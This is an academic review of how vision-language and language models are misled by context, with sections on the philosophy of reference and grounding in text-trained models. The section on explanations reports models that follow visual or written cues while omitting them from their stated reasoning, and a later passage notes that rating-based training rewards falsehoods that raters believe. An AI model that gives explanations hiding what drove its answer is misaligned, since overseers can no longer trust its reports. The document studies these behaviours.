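An accuracy score for a test like ORIC-Bench depends on how many of its questions are misleading. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) built a test called CueDial, which varies the share of misleading questions from none to half. They used it to ask 40 open models "is there a …?" questions. Some misleading questions asked about an absent object when the scene contained at least two objects that usually appear with it. Others used pictures containing misleading text, such as a sentence denying that a visible object was there.

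In CueDial, half the questions in every set have one correct answer and never mislead. The other half have the opposite answer, and only these can be misleading. If a model's error rate is *a* on the first half, *b* on the ordinary questions in the second half and *c* on the misleading ones, its expected error on the whole set is

½*a* + ½*b* + *d*(*c* − *b*),

where *d* is the share of all questions that mislead. Suppose one model gets 2% of ordinary questions wrong and 60% of misleading ones, while another gets 4% and 40% wrong. With no misleading questions, the first model is better, with an error of 2% against 4%. When half the questions mislead, it is worse, with 31% against 22%. The order changes once about one question in eleven misleads. These figures are invented, but Mohammad and Younis found something similar among 18 real models. Their ranking by errors on randomly chosen objects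 had almost nothing to do with their ranking by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested.

Mohammad and Younis measured how much a model relies on the scene by erasing an object from a photograph, leaving the objects that usually appear with it, and asking the model whether the erased object was there. Their measure is the model's error rate on this question minus its error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. The subtraction avoids counting a general habit of saying "yes", or the effect of traces left by the editing, as reliance on the scene. Models that scored higher on this measure also tended to report absent objects more often in unedited photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

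Models that relied heavily on the scene weren't generally the ones that relied on writing in the picture. The correlation between the two was −0.34, with a wide margin of error that included zero. So reliance on context shouldn't be treated as a single weakness that some models have and others lack.

The things that usually appear with an object don't always mislead models, either. Mohammad and Younis made sets of questions, 80% of them misleading, from three collections of photographs. The average model got 8% wrong on COCO, but 29% on OpenImages and 26% on Objects365. Two possible reasons for the difference are that many models were trained on COCO and that some labels are faulty. Mohammad and Younis had Claude Opus 5.5 check items where nearly every model's answer contradicted the label, and they removed the 835 it flagged from CueDial.

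The low figure for COCO is relevant to ORIC-Bench, which also uses COCO photographs. Even Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly reported 15% of the absent objects in ORIC-Bench as present. Li and colleagues picked those objects by their CLIP score, and CLIP may favor things that look like something in the picture, as a sheep looks like a cow. ORIC-Bench may therefore be hard partly because of ordinary visual similarity.

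A model's confidence is a poor indicator of these errors. When a picture had a sentence pasted on it saying that a visible object was absent, the misled models still gave their answers an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures. Choosing the most confident model for such pictures could produce an error rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the best available model's.

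### Words against images

In hospitals, images normally come with text, so text is a less unusual kind of evidence there than a sentence pasted on a photograph. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 240 chest X-rays. The models had to choose one of 12 findings, such as edema, pneumonia or "no finding". For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible wrong one. The models saw the same X-ray again with additional material that pointed towards the wrong finding.

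Lee and colleagues counted only the X-rays that a model had labelled correctly without any additional material, and asked how often its answer changed and whether it changed to the suggested finding. The averages across the ten models were:

| Misleading material | Correct answers that changed | Changed answers that matched the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% |
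| Reason for the examination | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Another patient's X-ray, supplied as an earlier one | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow pointing to the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Across all the changed answers, 74.6% of those changed by misleading text moved to the suggested finding, compared with 17.6% of those changed by misleading images. A model choosing at random among the 11 wrong findings would pick the suggested one about 9% of the time. So when misleading images changed an answer, they mostly did so without steering the model to the suggested finding.

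The models may seem to prefer words to pictures only because they are better at reading words. Without any additional material, they labelled only 8–36% of the X-rays correctly, and guessing would get 8%. Another patient's X-ray can suggest pneumonia only to a model that can recognise pneumonia in it, whereas a note more or less names the finding. Lee and colleagues accept that the images may have been less specific cues than the notes.

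The low accuracy also means that some of the "correct" answers were probably lucky guesses, and in those cases the note didn't override anything the model had seen. The weakest model was right about 20 of the 240 X-rays, as many as it would get by guessing. But among the models that got at least 20% right, the gap between text and images was about as large as in the whole group. Even when the additional material was reliable, models changed 29% of their correct answers on average. When an arrow pointed at the actual abnormality, they changed 42%.

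Following the note was a reasonable policy. The models' average accuracy was 66% with an accurate preliminary note and 9% with a misleading one. A person who could read only a third of X-rays correctly would be wise to defer to a colleague's note, though they would be wrong whenever the note was. We would say that this person had relied on the colleague's judgment, not that they lacked the concept of pneumonia or even that the X-ray had looked different to them.

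In a small follow-up with GPT-5.5, Lee and colleagues tested whether different instructions would help. Telling the model that the X-ray was the primary evidence made no clear difference. Telling it to prefer the X-ray whenever the text disagreed with it lowered the share of changed answers from 77% to 41% for notes and from 55% to 37% for earlier reports. So in many cases the model could still answer correctly despite the misleading note, which is evidence against the idea that the note had changed what the model could get from the image.

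Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, looked for the same thing more directly. They gave models a picture and a sentence with a word missing. In one example, the sentence is about women playing something on a beach, which suggests volleyball, but the picture shows the women playing soccer while men play volleyball. They picked out the cases in which a model, after seeing the picture, kept the wrong word it had chosen without it, and then asked the model simple questions about what the picture showed.

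The four models they compared usually agreed that soccer was being played (64–93% of such cases) and that the women were playing it (74–89%). But they rejected false descriptions, such as that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16–30% of cases. Fang and colleagues conclude that a model can register the right evidence and still fail to rule out the misleading alternative. However, the correct answer was "yes" to the questions about what was there and "no" to the false descriptions, so a model that tended to agree with everything would show much the same pattern. The models clearly had some tendency to agree, because even when the picture had corrected their first guess, they rejected only 53–61% of the false descriptions. But a constant tendency to agree wouldn't explain why this rate was on average 34 percentage points higher than the 16–30% in the other cases.

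Images can also distort judgments about words. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked models to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how easily a word calls up a mental image. An accompanying picture is irrelevant to this question, but the models often gave higher ratings when they were shown a photograph retrieved for the word. For words that are hard to picture, Gemma 3's typical error, measured against people's ratings, rose from 1.7 points to 2.7. Photographs retrieved for other words didn't consistently raise the ratings, so the models seem to have responded to the apparent match between word and picture. Jiang and colleagues found no comparable effect in 50 human participants. The models seem to let whatever accompanies a question affect the answer, without reliably separating evidence from irrelevant material. A simple preference for text is unlikely to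 explain this, because here pictures changed judgments about words.

### Explanations that mention the cue

Asking a model to explain its answer might reveal what misled it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations mention the cues it follows, and whether a model that mentions a cue is better at resisting it. Each cue recommended an answer, either through a written hint that the answer was correct or through marks on the image that pointed to it. These cues differ somewhat from misleading contexts like a beach or a jockey, because they indicate an answer outright.

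In a color-naming task, Qwen2.5-VL correctly reported that an eight-sided polygon was purple when it had no cue. With a misleading hint or misleading marks, it reported red as if it had seen that color, and didn't mention the cue. Rahimiakbar and colleagues then looked at 50 scenes that the model had got right without cues. Misleading marks alone led it to give the suggested wrong answer in 88% of them. Adding a written hint for the same answer raised this to 98%, but also made the model more likely to mention the cues. The share of scenes in which it went wrong without mentioning any cue fell from 80% to 12%.

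Of the 49 wrong answers with both cues present, 35 came with an explanation that mentioned only the written hint, and only eight came with one that mentioned the marks at all. The marks alone had misled the model in most of these scenes, so the explanations probably left out a cause of the answer. But Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't check whether the model could identify the marks when asked about them, so we can't tell whether it failed to notice them or failed to report them.

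Asking the model to disclose more didn't reliably help. With a prompt to state its visual evidence first and mention any cues, the model still answered wrongly on 39 of 40 polygon scenes, though it mentioned at least one cue in every wrong answer. On photographs with recolored objects, the same prompt raised the share of wrong answers from 83% to 95%. In another set of scenes, adding a warning that the hint might be incorrect led the model to mention the hint much more often, but it was misled exactly as often as before.

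Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested newer commercial models, listed as gpt-6-luna, claude-haiku-5-5 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite, on small sets of questions that each model had answered correctly without cues. With both cues present, gpt-6-luna was misled in none of 48 scenes with recolored objects, but it followed the cues in 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Claude-haiku-5-5 was misled in 2 of 49 scenes with recolored objects and in 19 of 21 questions about style and similarity, and it mentioned a cue in 15 of the latter. Gemini-3.5-flash-lite was misled in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and always mentioned a cue. How easily a cue misleads a model evidently depends on the task, perhaps because an object's color is much easier to see than a similarity between two pictures. The sets are too small to rank the models.

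Another experiment suggests that a model's explanation may reveal little about why it answered as it did. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL a ready-made explanation for each of 50 photographs, with misleading cues present, and let it choose the answer. It got 3 right with the explanations it had written under the influence of the cues and 30 right with those it had written when there were no cues. It got 38 right when given only its earlier answers, with no reasoning, and 1 right when given the better explanations with the answers removed. What remained of those explanations was mostly general talk about how to approach the question, so more informative ones might have helped more. But here the model relied almost entirely on the words that named a color, and it would have followed them whether or not they described anything it had detected in the picture.

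## What causal contact with things does a model trained on text have?

A language model trained only on text is causally connected to cows only through people who wrote about them. Cows affected these people, the people wrote, and training adjusted the model's weights to predict what they had written. This connection is long and runs through the writers' concepts, whereas a vision-language model has received pixels that record the light from actual cows.

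Suppose Jones mistakes a cow in a field for a horse one dark night. The next morning he writes in his diary, "There was a horse in the field", and a language model later receives this sentence. The sentence activates a state in the model that is usually active when a passage is about horses. If the state is about horses, the model has repeated Jones's mistake, but if it is about talk of horses, the model hasn't made a mistake, because Jones was talking about a horse.

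### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller argue that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (marks, sounds or bytes) and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text receives only form.
3. Nobody can work out the relation from form alone.
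4. So such a model can't learn what expressions mean.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell the story Bender and Koller use to support this. Two castaways on neighboring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that the octopus's skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it pick out an actual coconut. Knowing which other words go with "coconut" wouldn't help either, since the octopus has never encountered the things those words refer to.

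Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked a question such as how to build a coconut catapult. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the castaways may never notice that the octopus is answering. This version no longer predicts any failure in what the octopus does by telegraph, so it relies on our intuition that the octopus's signals mean nothing in themselves. That intuition is hard to assess, so it seems better to look at the premises.

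### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) reject the second premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt an example of theirs about Lucy, a student who has never heard of Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her statement is false, because Gödel proved incompleteness, but it is still about Peano. Lucy can refer to Peano, even though she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong, because she got the name from people who already used it for him.

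The example relies on Kripke's view that later speakers inherit the reference of a name, a view that Cappelen and Dever also apply to AI. Putnam and Burge argued similarly in the 1970s that someone can think about a kind of thing through their community's word for it, even if they understand the kind poorly. This view is called social externalism.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model is in Lucy's position. It gets the word "cow" from a community that uses the word for cows, so its inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". They think this history is enough for reference. The model wouldn't have to work out what "cow" refers to from patterns in the text, any more than Lucy had to work out who Peano was.

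Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a word's reference can depend on facts its user doesn't know, but they don't think a history of use is enough for a word to refer. Kripke said that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless, because an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and language models can't have those intentions.

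Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise by considering ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. They think most people would still call her statement false, which suggests that her intention helps to determine what she said.

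Mandelkern and Linzen expected this objection. They reply that if reference requires an intention, it can only be a very slight one, such as an intention to take part in a linguistic community. They know of no clear argument that models can or can't have such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention wouldn't settle which kind of bat Sita meant. But the intention they require isn't very demanding either, since Sita needn't be able to describe it. She has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and her implicit intention consists in one of these concepts explaining why she said "bat".

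This makes their second premise harder to defend. One of their reasons for it is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. That is true only of the vector a model starts with. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how each layer then updates a token's vector using the tokens before it. A model will presumably be in a different state at the word "bat" after a question about flying mammals than after a passage about baseball, and this difference will affect what it writes next. If a concept that explains Sita's words counts as her intention, it isn't obvious why this state couldn't count as the model's intention.

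Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the state only encodes which tokens go together, since training rewarded the model for predicting tokens. But then their argument depends on what the state is about, and the ambiguity of "bat" doesn't help decide that.

### Public words and internal states

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about the words a model produces, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't follow that anything inside the model represents cows. A photocopy of a book about cows is about cows, although nothing in the photocopier is. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use this comparison to suggest that a model's outputs could get their meaning from the text it was trained on. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a particular text, whereas a model produces new text. They think readers give these outputs meaning by pretending that a competent speaker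 produced them, as readers might with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence.

Conversely, a model might have a concept of cows even if the sentences it produces aren't assertions, if its activations can refer to things and be true or false. Goldstein and Levinstein are mainly interested in whether activations can do this.

Social externalism could connect the two questions, because it says that a person's concept often gets its content from the word that goes with it. Most people's concept of uranium is an example. A state in a model might likewise get its content from the word "cow" if it were suitably linked to that word. However, some philosophers who accept this for chatbots deny it for bare language models, which only continue a text. They argue that a system can represent cows only if some part of it has a function that concerns cows. A bare model's function is to produce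 likely text, which only requires it to represent facts about text. It could correctly answer who was king of England before John by representing which sentences are common, and we would also expect it to repeat common misconceptions.

A chatbot could have a function that concerns things outside language. Suppose a farmer describes a sick cow to a veterinary chatbot. If the chatbot's function is to find out what is wrong with the cow, whether it succeeds depends on the cow. The chatbot has never perceived a cow, but on this view that only makes its understanding incomplete, which social externalism allows. But asking a bare model the same question wouldn't change the model's function, just as driving in a nail with a shoe doesn't make the shoe a hammer.

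This distinction seems reasonable, but it can't depend on whether we call a model a chatbot. A chatbot's states come partly from its earlier training on predicting text, so the argument works only if later training gave some of those states a function that concerns cows.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show how that could happen. They start from a puzzle that Stevan Harnad published in 1990 about someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition only leads to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version the vector grounding problem. The problem is whether a model's vectors can be about anything outside language, independently of how people interpret them.

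Researchers use "grounding" for several things. It can mean linking words to sensory and motor states, to other words or to a store of facts, or reaching a shared understanding in conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all of these connect representations with other representations, and so don't explain how any representation comes to be about the world. They are looking for referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the only relevant kind, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

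The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given the states the function of carrying that information.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that few people have ever been in contact with enriched uranium. We can still think about it because we have heard or read about it from others, who may also have learned about it that way. They see a language model as one more link in such a chain. But people who learn about uranium from books have seen metals, held heavy things and talked to other people about objects in front of them. A text-trained model depends on people's reports for everything. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that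 this is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it prevents reference. If reports can connect someone to uranium, it isn't clear why they should stop doing so when someone has only reports. But the uranium example doesn't show that reports alone are enough, because everyone in it has had other contact with the world.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In the method they describe, the model gives several answers to a question and people rank them, partly by whether they are true. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a state survives because it helps the language model give true answers, it has acquired the function of carrying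 information about the world, and that it misrepresents when it leads to a false answer.

But the model's score depends directly on a prediction of what people would prefer, so training also rewards falsehoods that raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters usually prefer true answers because they are true. That seems plausible for simple questions about cows, but less so for questions that raters can't check.

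### Cows or talk of cows

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text could sometimes be enough without this further training. Their example is models trained on the moves of a board game. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the best-known one, Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained it on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or what the board looked like. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière say research on such models indicates that the encoded positions also affect the models' outputs.

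Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If the model's internal state is the same for all of them, it tracks the position rather than the particular sequence, which is a reason to say that it represents the board. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because a correct list of moves completely determines the board, whereas what Jones wrote didn't match the animal in the field.

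Something similar could be true of a cow state to some extent. It might become active for the word "cow", the French word "vache" and a description of an animal that chews the cud and gives milk, so it wouldn't be tied to any particular word. But someone who thinks the state represents talk of cows can count all these passages as talk of cows. This is the distality problem again, with words in place of pixels. Once we know what the text says, knowing whether there was really a cow doesn't help us predict the model's state.

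Roche and Sober's rule T5 selects whatever is most probable given the state. With images, that could be a cow rather than a pattern of pixels, but with text it seems to be talk of cows. The state also becomes active for novels, jokes and the sentence "There are no cows here", so when it is active, talk of cows is more probable than an actual cow that led to the text.

This may be a poor test of content. People also think about cows when they read novels or notice that a field is empty, and we don't conclude that they are thinking about talk of cows. A better test would use cases where the two contents make different states correct, as they do with Jones's diary. Common misconceptions look like another such case. Many people write that a cow has four stomachs, when it has one stomach with four chambers. A model trained only to predict text should probably expect "four". But a person who believes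 that cows have four stomachs is still thinking about cows, so repeating what people write doesn't show that a state is about what they write. We would also have to know whether the state's function was to help predict their words or get facts about cows right.

A thought experiment by Hattiangadi and Schoubye seems to support the view that a model trained on text has causal contact with talk of cows rather than with cows. They imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If texts in English\* had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as a model trained on English. They conclude that a model's outputs depend on statistical patterns, not on whether anyone could understand them.

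An externalist can accept that the weights alone don't determine what the model's states are about, and still reject the thought experiment's conclusion. Externalists already hold that two people with identical brains could think about different things if their surroundings differed. Likewise, the states of models with identical weights could be about cows here and about something else where people speak English\*. But if "cow" meant *horse* in English\* and the other words kept their meanings, its speakers would write about saddling and racing cows, and the statistics would change. To keep the statistics the same, many other words would have to change their meanings to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that the structure of the world shapes the patterns in which people use words, so form and meaning aren't as separate as Bender and Koller assume.

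The options may also go beyond cows and talk of cows. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could produce states whose contents don't match human concepts at all, because the distinctions that help with prediction may not be the ones we draw.

### Meaning from relations among words

Piantadosi and Hill reject Bender and Koller's first premise. They hold that meaning comes mostly from conceptual role, and that reference is an optional part of this role. They point out that "justice" has no obvious object, and that we can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. They also note that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online. You know what "postage stamp" means, they argue, but you can't have considered everything it might refer to, so reference can't determine the concept. They think the concept gets its meaning from its links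 with paying, letters and delivery.

Piantadosi and Hill then argue that text contains clues to these links because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Similarly, we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Another example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It never receives zinc ions as input, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. They conclude that if models can recover human conceptual roles from text in this way, the models have at least part of what we mean by our words. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut because it doesn't know what one looks like, much as people once didn't know that water is H₂O.

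The stamp example applies less well to cows. People decide what a stamp is for, so its links with paying and delivery may well settle what counts as one. Causal theorists also claim only that a concept is linked to the kind, not that anyone has to consider everything the concept refers to. The zinc example shows that a network can make good use of information about something missing from its input, but it doesn't explain why a state in the network would refer to zinc.

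Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a more general problem using the word "and", which should be the easiest case for conceptual role. An electrical circuit, like Facchin's two-symbol device, can follow the pattern of "and", but the pattern doesn't determine what the circuit's values stand for. Its output doesn't mean "and" unless its inputs already stand for statements that can be true or false. Similarly, a network of links among "cow", "milk" and "grass" doesn't determine what those words stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, and that something must connect the right one with our world.

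However, a few connections between words and things might be enough to help fix what many other words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 some color words with the numerical codes screens use for those colors, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. The model then did well at producing the codes for other color words, so it seems to have learned something from text about how colors are related. The examples gave it a way to match those relations with the codes. The experiment is only an analogy for how structure and reference might work together, since the codes were also text and the model was never shown a color.

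### How much a causal chain explains

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that words can inherit their reference, but thinks that a causal chain alone doesn't adequately explain it. A chain might explain why "Paris" refers to a city, but it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas when both have affected its training data. Rhee proposes that reference involves a "referential profile", which includes descriptions, memories, inferences and ways of correcting mistakes. We judge whether other people are referring to Paris by checking that they can use the word, tell cases apart and accept corrections, not by looking for a link inside their heads. A language model can acquire parts of such profiles from text and store them in its weights. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on human language.

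This matters for explaining what a model does. If a passage about Texas makes a model retrieve facts about France, the causal history of the word "Paris" won't explain the error. But it is less clear that reference requires a profile. Lucy has almost no profile of Peano, and the only thing she believes about him is false, yet she seems to refer to him. The ability to tell cases apart and accept corrections may be evidence that someone refers to a thing, rather than what makes them refer to it.

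### What images, tools and robots add

Images remove some of the people from the causal chain. If Jones had photographed the animal with a good flash, the picture would have carried information about a cow regardless of what he believed. But if he had captioned it "A horse in the field", training on the picture and caption together would have reintroduced his mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training has selected for something more.

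Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant called a sensorigraph. It records everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and a network learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network's states for words would be closely linked to sights, sounds and movements. But the network would still be learning from records of other people's contact with things, and its immediate task would still be to predict what comes next in a record. They allow that it would receive much more information about the world than a language model does, but they see this as a difference of degree.

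Tools can give a system contact with things while it is in use. If a language model could switch on a camera in the field, it could check Jones's report, much as he could have by walking up to the fence. A search that returned more of his diary would only give it more testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content would belong to the language model, the temporary state of the whole system or some module within it. The answer matters because a camera could provide information about a cow without changing the function of any state in the language model.

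A robot body doesn't automatically help either. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model that only translates spoken commands for a robot's controller doesn't gain any new ability to refer to things. They are more interested in recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of its movements. Training preserves at least some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot change things in the world as intended.

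This could help decide whether a state is about cows or about talk of cows. Suppose engineers trained a milking robot by rewarding it for the milk it collected. A plastic cow would give no milk whatever anyone called it, just as a pellet leaves a frog hungry. Training would then preserve the state that led the robot to approach an animal because of real cows, or at least things that give milk. A goat gives milk too, so the robot's training might still not settle whether the state means *cow*.

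## Can a misleading text change how a language model classifies things?

Suppose a language model reads a text about a cow and then calls the animal a horse. The text may have supplied false evidence, for example by reporting that the animal had a mane and neighed, which would leave the model in much the same position as Jones in the dark. Or the text may have redefined the label, for example by introducing "horse" as the word for cows on this farm, in which case the model's answer is correct. A text can also change which sense of a word is meant. In a passage about gymnastics, a horse is a piece of equipment, so a model that doesn't count it as an animal is correct. Only false evidence leads to an error about the thing itself, but a researcher who scores answers by the usual labels may count all three effects as errors.

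### Swapped labels

Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. A prompt might contain several reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in the examples, so that favorable reviews were labeled "negative" and unfavorable ones "positive". They did the same with five other two-label tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per label, and they scored the answers against the ordinary labels.

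OpenAI's text-davinci-002 classified 90.3% of reviews correctly when the examples had ordinary labels and 22.5% when the labels were swapped. With only two labels to choose from, it must have given the swapped answer for the other 77.5%. A model that could no longer tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones would have been right about half the time, so this one could still tell them apart. The swapped examples changed which word it used for each kind of review, but not its ability to sort them. It seems fairer to say that it had adopted a new use of "positive" than that it was wrong about three reviews in four.

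Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which normally have nothing to do with reviews. Large models lost little accuracy, which is further evidence that they can sort things without relying on the labels' usual meanings. Small models lost more. With swapped labels, small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell to about chance but no lower. Training models to follow instructions also made them less likely to follow the swapped labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while the versions trained to follow instructions never fell below chance.

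The models that resisted the examples weren't clearly wrong either. Such a prompt includes no statement that "positive" has a new meaning, so a reader could take the examples for clerical errors.

A later experiment makes this conflict explicit. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). His prompts for reviews told the model to classify their sentiment, and then gave up to eight examples with the labels swapped. For tasks with three labels, he moved each label on to the next. These are some of his results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

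| Task | Correct, no examples | Correct, eight ordinary examples | Correct, eight swapped examples | Followed the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short reviews | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples can't redefine a label for models of this size. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this measure counts only answers that match both the correct label and its swapped counterpart. The two labels are always different, so even a model that followed every swap would score zero.

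The table shows that on reviews, the model followed the swap about half the time. This could mean that it sometimes followed the instruction and sometimes the examples, or that its answers were close to random. On duplicate questions, the model was much more accurate with swapped examples than with none. Krishna Kumar suggests that even wrongly labelled examples give a model some information about a task it initially does badly.

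He also used far fewer examples than Wei and colleagues. One swapped example lowered the model's accuracy on reviews by 5–10 percentage points, and eight lowered it by more than 40, so a longer prompt might have pushed it well below chance. However, the labels' usual meanings seem to influence models even with longer prompts. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested models from the LLaMa and Falcon families, and even with the most examples used for each task, they usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones. All of these models are now old or small, so the results are weak evidence of how readily the best current models would accept a new use of a label.

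### One wrong suggestion

People who mislead a model in ordinary use are more likely to make a single wrong suggestion than to swap every label. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of things, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the matching word, in this case "moon". The model gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one worked example about some other thing, and 89.5% of the time after 24 examples.

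Xu and colleagues then put a misleading example in the prompt, pairing the description they were about to ask about with a capital letter, a random string or an unrelated word. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples about other things, the model gradually went back to the ordinary word.

They take this to show that the model used its knowledge of how concepts are related to disregard misleading information. But copying was sensible at first, because nothing else in the prompt suggested what kind of answer was wanted. If the only worked example says that Earth's natural satellite is "K", then "K" is the obvious reply to the same description. If the prompt also includes twenty examples with ordinary words, "K" looks like a mistake.

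Another possible explanation for the model's recovery is that any single example had less influence as the prompt got longer, whether or not it was correct. Adding examples about other things also weakened the effect of a correct example for the same description, slightly lowering the model's accuracy until it eventually fell below its usual level.

### A raccoon that looks like a skunk

Some experiments swap labels to test how a model uses a word, while others test whether describing a thing's appearance can mislead a model about what kind of thing it is. The latter have used stories from Frank Keil's studies of children. In one story, doctors shave off some of a raccoon's fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looks just like a skunk. Kindergartners tend to say it is a skunk, while older children and adults often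 say it is still a raccoon.

According to *childhood essentialism* (2025), such tasks indirectly test whether children assume that a category has a deeper, hidden reality. Researchers can't just ask what the essence is, because people may believe it exists without knowing anything about it.

Readers of the story have more information than Jones had, because they read that the animal started as a raccoon, whereas nobody told Jones that the animal in the field was a cow. Someone who answers "skunk" therefore either gives appearance too much weight or uses "skunk" for anything that looks and smells like one.

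Zhang, She and colleagues (2023), in *You are what you're for*, gave stories from several such studies to a version of GPT-3 and to BLOOM, an open model, and asked for 50 answers in each condition. On Keil's stories, GPT-3 agreed with the majority of his participants 49% of the time and BLOOM 42%. On stories by Hampton and colleagues, in which an animal comes to look and act like another, GPT-3's agreement was 91%. But most people say that the animal in those stories *has* become the other one, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a model resists misleading appearances.

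Zhang and colleagues then wrote new stories for a later version of GPT-3. In one, scientists perform a procedure to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken, but it doesn't produce eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. The model had to say whether it was a chicken or a worm. Other versions varied the thing's appearance and purpose separately. Similar stories were about artifacts, such as beds, and non-living natural things, such as clouds.

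Changing the thing's purpose made the model about 80 percentage points more likely to say that it had become something new. Changing its appearance had an effect of only 11 points. When the stories described what the thing was made of instead of its purpose, the effect was 46 points for changing the material and 26 for changing the appearance. The effects were much weaker in BLOOM, and many of its answers were unclear.

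Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 sorts things by their essential properties, and that language alone may be enough to pass on the belief that things have essences. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 associates "chicken" more strongly with "produce eggs" than with a remark about looks. The purposes in the stories came from GPT-3's own answers to questions such as what a chicken is for, so the stories used phrases it already associated with each word. Zhang and colleagues reply that judging whether something persists through a radical change is the classic test of essentialism. But GPT-3 might pass that test by association, so passing may not show that it sorts things by their essential properties.

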